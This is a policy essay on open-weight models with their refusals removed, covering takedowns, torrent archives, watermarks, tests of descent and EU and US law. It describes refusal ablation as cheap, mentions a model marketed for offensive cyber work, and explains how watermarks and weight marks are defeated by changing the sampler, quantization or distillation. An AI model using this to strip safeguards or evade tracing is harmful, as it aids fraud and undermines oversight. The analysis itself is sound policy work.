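Models without refusals test this policy. Many are "abliterated", meaning altered by refusal ablation. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", the name of a tool that removes refusals.

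Counts that don't rely on tags are higher. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already identified over 11,000 uncensored models by tracing how models on sites such as Hugging Face derive from one another. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, collected everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published, and had GPT-5 sort the results. They found 12,360 repositories (project pages that hold files) connected with removing safeguards:

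| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Harmful training datasets | 178 |

Together they make up about 0.4% of the models on the site. Two thirds are compressed copies, which are the most likely to fit on a laptop or phone. These copies outnumber the originals by more than two to one, so a moderator who removes only the originals leaves most of the supply in place.

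### One removal in October

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader, Audnai, had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker reports that in November Audnai still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, to users who accepted certain conditions, and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Another uploader's version of GLM-5.3, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", also remained available. Its makers said they had tested it on producing ransomware and keyloggers. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one model and left the others.

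The policy may explain part of the difference, because it concerns what an upload is designed to do. Removing a model's refusals doesn't show that someone designed it for attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". Hugging Face needed a model that refused fewer requests to investigate its own break-in. A rule based on purpose allows such work, but it also lets an uploader avoid removal by describing the same file more blandly. The policy doesn't explain why a model openly advertised for attacks stayed up.

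Moderators also miss material that clearly breaks the rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site explicitly made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, which Hugging Face's policy forbids. Casper and colleagues say moderation is difficult partly because hosts have to assess a constant stream of new models with many different designs. Testing what each model does after further fine-tuning would take far more work than reading its description.

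Before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai said it would not be able to control how people modified them, Axios reported. The model's permissive licence probably gave Z.ai little basis for demanding the file's removal in October. Hugging Face could remove the file whether or not Z.ai objected to it.

### What a takedown changes

Taking a model down from one site can prevent most of its spread, though it doesn't recall copies people have already downloaded. In an invented example, people download an altered model 1,000 times a week, and the host removes it after three weeks. The 3,000 downloaded copies keep working. Someone then uploads the model to a less popular site, where people download it 100 times a week. That adds 4,900 downloads over the remaining 49 weeks of the year, for a total of 7,900, compared with 52,000 if the first site had left the model up.

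The benefit depends on how many people follow the model to its new host. When payment companies pressured Civitai, a site for image models, it announced that it would ban models of real people and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The advance warning was fair to uploaders, but it also gave people time to save the files.

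Other groups are preparing for a time when no large site will host a model. They use BitTorrent, which lets people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it. Each downloader checks the pieces against a published list of fingerprints, so nobody has to trust the sender. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises links "that can never be taken down". A link may well outlast any website, but it works only while someone is still sharing the file.

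Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, examined a members-only BitTorrent archive that gives members credit for sharing models, at four times the basic rate if theirs is the only copy. The public catalogue holds enough information for someone else to rebuild the network if the site disappears. On 30 November 2026 it listed 33 models, of which 23 had their refusals removed. The smallest took up 2.7 GB.

Such archives don't yet replace Hugging Face. New members of LibreAGI need an invitation or approval, and outsiders can't easily download the files. All 30 of the original repositories were still freely available on Hugging Face when Park checked. The archive accepts only models under the Apache 2.0, MIT or Qwen licences, which excludes Llama. A licence can therefore limit distribution even among people trying to make takedowns pointless. However, four of the archive's entries were labelled Apache 2.0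 although their original pages gave different terms.

### Watermarks in text

To act on a copy, a provider or host first has to recognise it. One approach is to watermark the text that a model produces. In a common method, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two halves, which change at every step. It then makes tokens from one half, the "green" half, slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens:

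z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

G is the number of green tokens and T is the total. Ordinary text should be about half green, which gives a z near 0. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts. If someone rewrites half the tokens, about 120 will be green and z falls to 2.8 or less. Chance alone would produce a score of 2.8 or higher about once in 400 texts, which is far too often to justify accusing anyone.

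A high score on a watermark test shows that the text came from software using the key being tested, but not who ran it. The program that picks each token adds the watermark, so the holder of an open-weight model can switch the watermark off or use a different program, without having to rewrite any text.

### Marks in the weights

A provider can train the preference for green tokens into the model itself, so that the watermark remains no matter which program runs the weights. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which such watermarks became undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning. This is a serious weakness for edge models, because most people run them quantized.

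Alternatively, the provider can teach the model an odd response to a secret prompt. Anyone who can send prompts to a suspect model can test for that response, even if the model is inside an app. A match is good evidence of where the model came from if no other model would give the same answer by chance.

A third kind of mark is a pattern in the numbers themselves. In a simple version, the provider uses a secret key to pick +1 or −1 for each weight, called r, and adds a tiny amount δ × r to the original weight w. To test a suspect file with weights w′, it computes:

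c = average of r × (w′ − w)

The result, c, is δ for an exact copy and close to 0 for a copy without the mark. Quantization adds a rounding error to each weight, but if these errors are unrelated to the key, they nearly cancel out across the model. With 3 billion weights and rounding errors 100 times as large as δ, the remaining error in c is about 0.002 × δ.

That calculation assumes the weights are still in their original order. Someone who has the weights can rearrange the network's internal units without changing its answers, and the tester would then have to work out the new order first. According to Casper and colleagues, some methods of this kind are hard to remove but still fail against distillation or a combination of several changes. Distillation defeats them because it copies none of the old model's weights.

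Everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file, so a mark in the weights identifies the model but not the person who leaked or altered it. In a staged release, the provider could give each approved researcher a copy with a different mark and trace a leaked copy to the researcher who received it.

### Tests of descent

A provider that put no identifying mark in its model can still test whether a suspect model was derived from it. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they learned from the same text. Fine-tuning, however, usually changes each weight only slightly. A tester can therefore measure how closely two sets of weights match and calculate how likely such a match would be if the models had been trained independently.

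A close match shows that two models share ancestry, but not which came first, who made the changes, or whether a new version is dangerous. Testing one pair of models takes few resources, according to Casper and colleagues, but comparing a single model with everything on Hugging Face would take about 3 million tests, with possibly thousands of new models uploaded each day. Existing methods are mostly designed for models with one parent, so they work poorly on merged models. They also work poorly on distilled models and when people deliberately hide a model's origin. A newer method that needs only a model's answers might help with distillation.

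Uploaders can also state where a model came from. Hugging Face has a label for naming the parent model, and *The ATOM Report* used it to track descendants. Hobbyists are happy to say that they started from Ministral 3, but this method misses any model whose uploader leaves the label blank.

The school developer has an easier problem, because she wants to know whether her copy is unaltered. She can compute the file's checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with the one on the provider's own page. If the two match, nobody has tampered with the file since it was published. A checksum can't help a provider find altered copies, since even a harmless change to the file produces a different checksum.

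Providers have reported little use of tracing tools. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and for several popular image and video models. They found no mention of identifying marks or of tests for whether one model was derived from another, though some providers may use them without saying so.

### One copy, from download to laptop

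Suppose Meta had marked the weights of Llama 3.2 3B and supplied software that watermarks the model's text. A man downloads the model from Meta's page, removes its refusals and uploads the result to Hugging Face under a new name, without the licence. A second person compresses that version to 4 bits and uploads it again. A fraudster downloads the compressed file, disconnects his laptop from the internet and uses the model to write fraudulent emails.

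| Stage | Licence | Hosting site | Text watermark | Mark or descent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download from Meta's page | Covers someone who gave contact details | Can refuse access | Works with Meta's software | Works |
| Alteration at home | Broken, but Meta doesn't know | Has no control | Stops if he changes the software | Nobody else has the file to test |
| Upload under a new name | Meta can complain if it recognises the model | Can remove the file | Off | Works if the mark survived or the weights still match |
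| Compressed copy | Second uploader may not know the terms | Has to find and remove this file too | Off | Mark may have faded; descent is probably still detectable |
| Fraudster's laptop | Meta doesn't know who he is | Has no control | Off | Nobody else has the file to test |

The best chance to act is when the altered weights are uploaded, because they are then in public view and an identifiable company is hosting them. Once the file is on the fraudster's laptop, only the emails leave it, and they carry no watermark. Police who seized the laptop could test the weights, but they would already have found the fraudster by other means. The contact details that Meta collected, if real, belong to the first man, and thousands of other people may have given theirs for the same download.

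### People who don't want to be found

One could object that licences and tracing work only on people willing to be found, because a fraudster won't accept the licence, name the parent model or leave the watermark on, as a school developer would. On this view, a provider that relies on them burdens honest users and learns nothing about the others.

Most people, whatever their intentions, still get their models through a few sites and companies. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal could strip out a model's safeguards without help, but that offering the stripped model to everyone is very different. A host that removed such models from its search results would deter casually curious people, including a pupil looking for something to replace the homework app.

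Enforcement can also target companies that build on these models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* identifies 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that include, recommend or default to one of them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a firm that sells access to altered models, including GLM-5.3, through a web browser. Its customers don't hold the weights, so the firm has as much control as any other company that hosts a model. A payment processor or a court could put pressure on it, as payment companies did with Civitai.

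Hosting companies can limit how widely altered models spread and how easily casual users find them, but they can't stop a fraudster who already has a copy, because he no longer needs them. They also have little time to act before someone downloads a phone-sized model, since a 2 GB file takes less than three minutes at 100 megabits per second.

Relying on hosts also gives one company a great deal of power. If Hugging Face removed every model without refusals, it would stop some fraudsters but also take tools away from security researchers. Huang has promised that, under Nvidia's ownership, the site will stay open to models from every provider. Nvidia also makes open-weight models, so a competitor will decide which altered copies of other providers' models stay online.

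## What law can require of providers, deployers and holders

Hugging Face chose which altered copy of GLM-5.3 to remove in October, but a law could dictate that choice. Law can also require a provider to test a model before release, a deployer to filter an app, or a fraudster to repay his victims. It applies to people and companies, so it still works where nobody can change the software, but only against those a court can find.

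Most recent AI laws and bills apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Many models that run on phones fall below these thresholds, so the requirements don't apply to them.

### Providers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and the Act covers it wherever the provider is based, as long as the provider offers it in the EU. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use training computation as the main test of what counts. A common estimate is:

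training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A 3B model trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations

The guidelines set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP of training compute for models that can generate text, speech, images or video, so this model is just above it. It would fall below the threshold if it were trained on fewer than about 5.6 trillion tokens, as would a 1B model trained on all 10 trillion. Ministral 3 is harder to place because Mistral made it by cutting down a larger model, whose training also contributed to its capabilities.

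| Training operations | Status under the Act | Duties if the licence is free and open |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²³ | Usually not a general-purpose model | None of these |
| 10²³ to 10²⁵ | General-purpose model | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| Above 10²⁵ | Presumed to carry systemic risk | All duties, including risk evaluation and incident reports |

Other providers in the middle row must also write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act exempts open-source providers from both duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and the provider publishes the weights and a description of the architecture. Mistral's Apache 2.0 licence meets the first condition. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence probably doesn't, because companies with over 700 million users need Meta's permission, and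 the guidelines rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users.

For a model like Ministral 3, the Act at most requires Mistral to respect copyright and describe its training data. Neither duty covers what happens when someone removes the model's refusals. Mistral could publish the model without a worst-case evaluation and still comply.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, about 55 times the total for the 3B model. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its capabilities or number of users. It could therefore designate a very capable phone model, though nothing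 suggests that it plans to.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Mistral could obey only by deleting its download page, since such an order wouldn't bind people who already have copies.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

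Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who changes a model takes on a provider's duties in the EU if the change uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. That threshold is 6 × 10²² operations for the 3B model above. The table is based on a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

| Change to the 3B model | Training tokens | Operations | Cost |
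|---|---|---|---|
| The hobbyist's friendly conversations | 3 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | About 11 cents |
| 500 steps that remove the refusals | 11 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | About 40 cents |
| A change that reaches the threshold | 3.3 trillion | 6 × 10²² | About $125,000 |

The hobbyist would have to do about a million times as much training to become a provider. Quantization, merging and refusal ablation need little or no training, so they hardly count towards that threshold. A modifier who crosses it has duties only for the change, such as documenting the new training data.

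The hobbyist probably falls outside the Act for another reason. The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and he has no business and gives his version away.

The one-third rule makes sense for paperwork, since a school that adapts a model shouldn't have to document the training of the whole model. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a change that costs 40 cents can remove every refusal, and one costing $125,000 might be harmless, such as teaching the model Finnish.

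Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, takes the opposite approach in a draft statute that treats anyone who fine-tunes a model or substantially modifies its weights as the developer of the new version. The draft also lists open-weight release and on-device distribution among the ways of providing a model, so Ball at least considered edge models. Under this definition, the hobbyist who fine-tunes a model for 11 cents is a developer. Whether that is reasonable depends on a developer's duties. Labeling the new version and naming its parent would be easy and would help people trace copies. The fraudster would ignore that duty as well as any duty to commission a risk assessment, but the second would end fine-tuning by hobbyists who obey the law.

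A rule could instead depend on the effect of a change, for example by placing duties on anyone who publishes a version that refuses much less often than the original. This would match the danger better than a count of operations. But fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals without a hobbyist noticing, so hobbyists could break the rule by accident unless it came with a cheap standard test.

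### Who pays when an altered model does harm

Duties to document and test are separate from liability, which determines who compensates a victim. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies have contributed to a system.

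The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a more general law, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim without proving negligence. If a pupil suffered a recognised psychological injury because of the homework app, the family could claim against the school developer as the app's manufacturer. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer.

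The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect hobbyists. It is less clear whether the exclusion protects Mistral, which gives the weights away but also sells access to the same models. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money that someone was tricked into sending by a fraudulent email.

In the United States, liability mostly depends on how state courts apply general rules about negligence and defective products. If someone used a modified model to commit fraud, the provider could argue that whoever removed the model's refusals caused the harm. The victim could reply that the provider knew people would remove them, since people have done so to thousands of models. Courts have often held companies responsible for misuse they could foresee, but the provider of a 3B model could also point out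 that the fraudster had dozens of similar models to choose from.

### Providers under the American bills

Congress was considering three serious bills on advanced AI in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

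Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require providers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Jacobs' office had announced its outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three, though Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.

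Critics of the SAFE draft object that it would require a licence to publish and extend liability to people downstream of the provider. Going by Hashim and colleagues' comparison, "licensing" describes MONITOR better, because a licence makes the provider wait for approval, whereas under a power to block, the government must act to stop a release.

The two differ less for open weights, though, than for hosted models. Blocking a release is useful only before the weights are uploaded, so a regulator with that power would want to see the model early, and a cautious provider would wait for its decision. The objection about liability depends on whom the final bill treats as the developer of an altered copy, which could still change because the bill is a discussion draft.

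The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how much the definitions matter. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 500 times the number used to train the 3B model, and its duties grow with the size of the company. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
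|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | Publish a report by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish a risk framework, register, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

Publishing weights can trigger these duties again. If a company hosts a model and later releases the weights, the bill counts this as a substantial modification if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The company must then publish a new report with the results of any such assessment, but it doesn't need permission to release the weights. Breaking the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

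The definition of a frontier model is less clear about fine-tuning. It adds the computation used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original run counts no matter who carried it out, a hobbyist who spends a dollar altering a frontier model becomes a frontier developer and must publish a report. He has no such duty if only his own computation counts. A court might well prefer the second reading, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

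Developers must file an incident report for any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights. A permissive licence such as MIT authorises users to remove refusals, so the developer has nothing to report when they do. Meta's licence and others like it forbid this, so the developer might have to report every uncensored copy it learns about. Developers could therefore avoid reporting by choosing a looser licence, which the drafters presumably did not intend.

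The bill's definition of catastrophe also excludes most harms likely to come from a phone model, such as ordinary fraud, harassment and unsuitable answers to children. It covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons, serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

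For the harms the bill covers, a provider can discount information that the public could get elsewhere, but not if the other source is also a foundation model. A provider therefore couldn't rely on this exclusion just by showing that earlier open-weight models already gave the same answers, which is a common argument that a release adds little marginal risk.

The regulator could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. That makes sense if dangerous models require more and more computation. If developers instead keep fitting the same ability into smaller models, the threshold will cover a smaller share of dangerous models each year, and Congress would have to pass a new law to correct it. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models avoids this problem but leaves providers less sure which obligations apply to them.

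Senate leaders worked on a separate bill during the summer. Drawing on a Reuters report, Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require products to be designed with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain releases, and companies could challenge the government in court. This bill, too, would apply only to the most capable models. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

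### Emergency orders and altered copies

One provision of the July FRONTIER text could apply to a phone model. If a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order its developer to suspend or restrict it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger persisted. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

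Unless it stated otherwise, the order would also apply to fine-tuned, quantized, pruned or merged versions of the model. It would cover a phone-sized model pruned from a frontier model, even if the developer had made it before the order. It would cover a model distilled from the frontier model's outputs only if the developer made it after the order. Providers often make small models by pruning or distilling larger ones, and the rule takes this origin into account, unlike the computation threshold.

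However, the order wouldn't bind everyone who has such a copy. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, it binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. If Commerce issued an order against an open-weight frontier model a week after release, and the model had been downloaded as often as gpt-oss-120b, about 100,000 times a day, there would already have been about 700,000 downloads.

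- The provider would have to take down its own page and stop helping others to distribute the model.
- A hosting site that kept serving the provider's page after hearing of the order would probably be acting together with the provider. If an unrelated user had uploaded a separate copy, that would be much harder to show.
- A company that had built the model into an app under a contract with the provider might have to stop. A company that had simply downloaded it probably wouldn't.
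- The hobbyist and the fraudster could keep their copies, along with whoever else accounted for the 700,000 downloads.

An order could still be worth issuing because it would cut off the most convenient source of the model and prevent the provider from releasing a stronger version. It would work much better before release, which the bill allows because the Secretary can restrict development as well as deployment.

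### Deployers

In the EU's AI Act, a "deployer" is a person or organization that uses an AI system in its work, such as a school. The developer who sells the homework app under her own name is the provider of an AI system, and she has more duties than Mistral, which provided the model inside it.

At a minimum, she has to make sure pupils know they are talking to a machine. If the app also grades their work and uses the grades to decide what they study next, it probably counts as high-risk, because the Act lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Once they do, she will have to manage risks throughout the life of the app, test it, keep automatic logs, and arrange for a person to oversee it. If the app breaks the rules, she must correct it, disable it, withdraw it or recall it.

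These duties would require her to use the control she has over her own app, and would give her a reason to keep that control. They are poorly suited to an app that works offline, because logs on a pupil's phone are of little use until the phone connects, and collecting them would weaken the privacy that made a local model attractive.

In the United States, state law could apply to her. The July FRONTIER text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the targets as closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the bill left states free to regulate deployers and users, and to protect minors from harm by AI systems. State rules on children's chatbots could therefore apply to a homework app regardless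 of which model it runs or what happens to the bill.

Rules like these work on deployers who want to stay in business. They have the most effect on careless deployers, who might never add a classifier unless a law, an insurer or a customer required it. The duties are harder for a single developer, who has to keep the records herself, than for a large company that can hire someone to do it. If they are heavy enough, she may switch to a locked model built into the phone, where Apple or Google has done some of the work.

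### Export controls and sanctions

Governments have the most trouble reaching holders abroad, so some try to restrict exports. An export control directive issued in June made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It affected every customer because, according to Khawam, Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time.

No such directive could have worked on Ministral 3, because its weights are already abroad and no company checks who runs them. US export rules also generally exclude software and information that anyone can freely obtain. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the government abandoned it that May.

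Export controls can still affect what surrounds the weights.

| Target of the control | Effect on a very large open-weight model | Effect on a 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before release | Could prevent or delay publication | The same, if the rule covers small models |
| Copies after release | None | None |
| Advanced chips | Limits who can train it or run it for many users | Almost none, since an ordinary phone can run it |
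| Hosting and cloud services | Can cut off users who lack their own servers | Little, since users need the site for only one download |
| The company that made it | Can slow its next model | Can slow its next model |

Most of these controls do little to restrict edge models, because edge models need so little computing power. A government that keeps chips from a foreign company may well delay its next frontier model, but this does not restrict a model that is already on people's phones.

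In July 2026 US officials threatened to act against Chinese AI companies. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms on it. Adding Moonshot to the list wouldn't by itself forbid Americans to download its models.

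Sanctions could go further and bar Americans from dealing with a company at all, which would make hosting sites and businesses wary of its models. But the main US sanctions law exempts informational materials, and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify.

The complaint in July was mostly about copying, with Kratsios accusing Moonshot of stealing technology. A company that trained without distillation could publish an equally dangerous model without giving Washington the same grounds for complaint. Uren also cites Ball and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who doubt that distillation explains how good the Chinese models have become.

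Uren reports that the Chinese government was considering export limits on AI technology, including new open-weight models. The government has presented AI as a global public good, and Chinese companies have used open releases to win acceptance abroad. But Uren expects the government to grow uncomfortable as the models become better at hacking and people keep removing their safeguards.

Alibaba nevertheless released the weights of Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 on 14 August. If Beijing stopped such releases, the school developer would have fewer new models, while the fraudster could keep using old ones, which are probably good enough for writing fraudulent emails.

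The July FRONTIER text would also limit this kind of improvisation by federal officials. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through an emergency order. An export directive issued on those grounds would be unenforceable, though one with a different justification might be enforceable.

### Licensing, safe harbours and leaving open weights alone

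Some people want developers to need a licence before they release a model, because nobody can undo a release. Schiff's bill would require approval for advanced models, and in the Senate talks Amy Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test theirs. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect make official the Trump administration's current practice, which is voluntary on paper. According to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026), an executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government early access to a model, and its section on evaluations doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

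Of these proposals, only a licence takes effect while the provider still has full control of the model. But a regulator could examine only a tiny fraction of the models on Hugging Face, so any workable licence needs a threshold, and a threshold based on computation will exempt nearly all phone models.

A safe harbour usually means that a provider that takes a set of precautions can't be sued over certain harms, or has a strong defence if it is. For an edge model, the precautions might include a worst-case evaluation, tested 4-bit files and a classifier that developers can switch on easily. This would give a provider like Mistral a reason to do work that the EU's AI Act doesn't require of it. But the list could go out of date, and providers might do only what is on it, while victims could lose the right to sue.

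Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the leading American labs the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, the labs would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed independent risk evaluations. The exemption would cover cooperation between competitors and would not change liability for harm.

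The aim is to win developers back from Chinese models, which the institute describes as easier to jailbreak. That would help the school developer, who could plan around the next release, but it would do little to stop the fraudster, because people can remove the refusals from American models too.

The July FRONTIER text would also protect licensed outside verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The model's developer would not get this protection.

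In an industry letter of 24 July 2026, the signatories ask Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open weights. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google, according to EconoTimes. They argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can adapt a downloaded model instead of training their own or paying frontier-model prices, and that users gain more control over their data. They also concede that developers may have little oversight after the weights are released, and that later versions can be hard to identify.

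Several signatories have a stake in the outcome. Nvidia, which put the letter together, sells the chips that people use to run open models. But the benefits are real, and Uren, who does not sell chips, also opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models. He cites Hugging Face, which used one to investigate its own break-in.

Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic didn't sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban. Masnick replies that the limits Anthropic favours would remove what makes open models useful.

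| Proposal | Would it reach a 3B model? | Which holder would notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Probably not, if it has a computation threshold | None |
| Safe harbour from lawsuits | Yes, if small providers can join | The school developer and the hobbyist, through better defaults |
| Antitrust bargain | Only if a lab chose to release one | The school developer, through more choice |
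| Duties on deployers | Yes, through the app | The school developer |
| No special limits | Ordinary law still applies | The fraudster, if the police find him |

Fraud is already a crime, whichever model a person uses. A new law about model weights adds little to the case against fraudsters, and the hard part is finding them. More money for fraud investigators might reduce fraudulent emails more than any of the bills in Congress would.

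### Whether weights are speech

Any American rule that requires permission to publish weights may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that lawmakers should build speech protections into any licensing regime anyway.

The closest precedents come from export controls on encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A publisher of weights can argue that researchers also study and learn from them. The government can answer that nobody reads three billion numbers and that people who download them mainly want to run the model. It can also say that it is regulating what the model does, not the ideas in it. Courts have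 given the government more room for rules of that kind.

If weights do count as speech, the design of a licence matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, get a prompt ruling from a court, and bear the burden of proof. The emergency orders in the July FRONTIER text meet these conditions only in part. The Secretary has to justify an order at a hearing, but within the Commerce Department. During a provisional order's 45 days, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. Once the order became final, the developer would have to sue, and a judge could overturn the order only for reasons such as arbitrariness or legal error.

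A bill could fix this by requiring the government to go to court within days. The delay would carry some risk for a hosted model, because people could misuse it before the court ruled. For open weights, the order would have to stay in force until the ruling, since a provider could otherwise publish the weights first and make the ruling pointless.

The free-speech objection would be strongest against a licensing rule that covered small models and the people who modify them. A frontier developer with billions in revenue can afford to apply for a licence. But a hobbyist who has made Ministral 3 chattier, or a researcher who has removed a model's refusals to learn how they work, would probably not post the result if that required permission.
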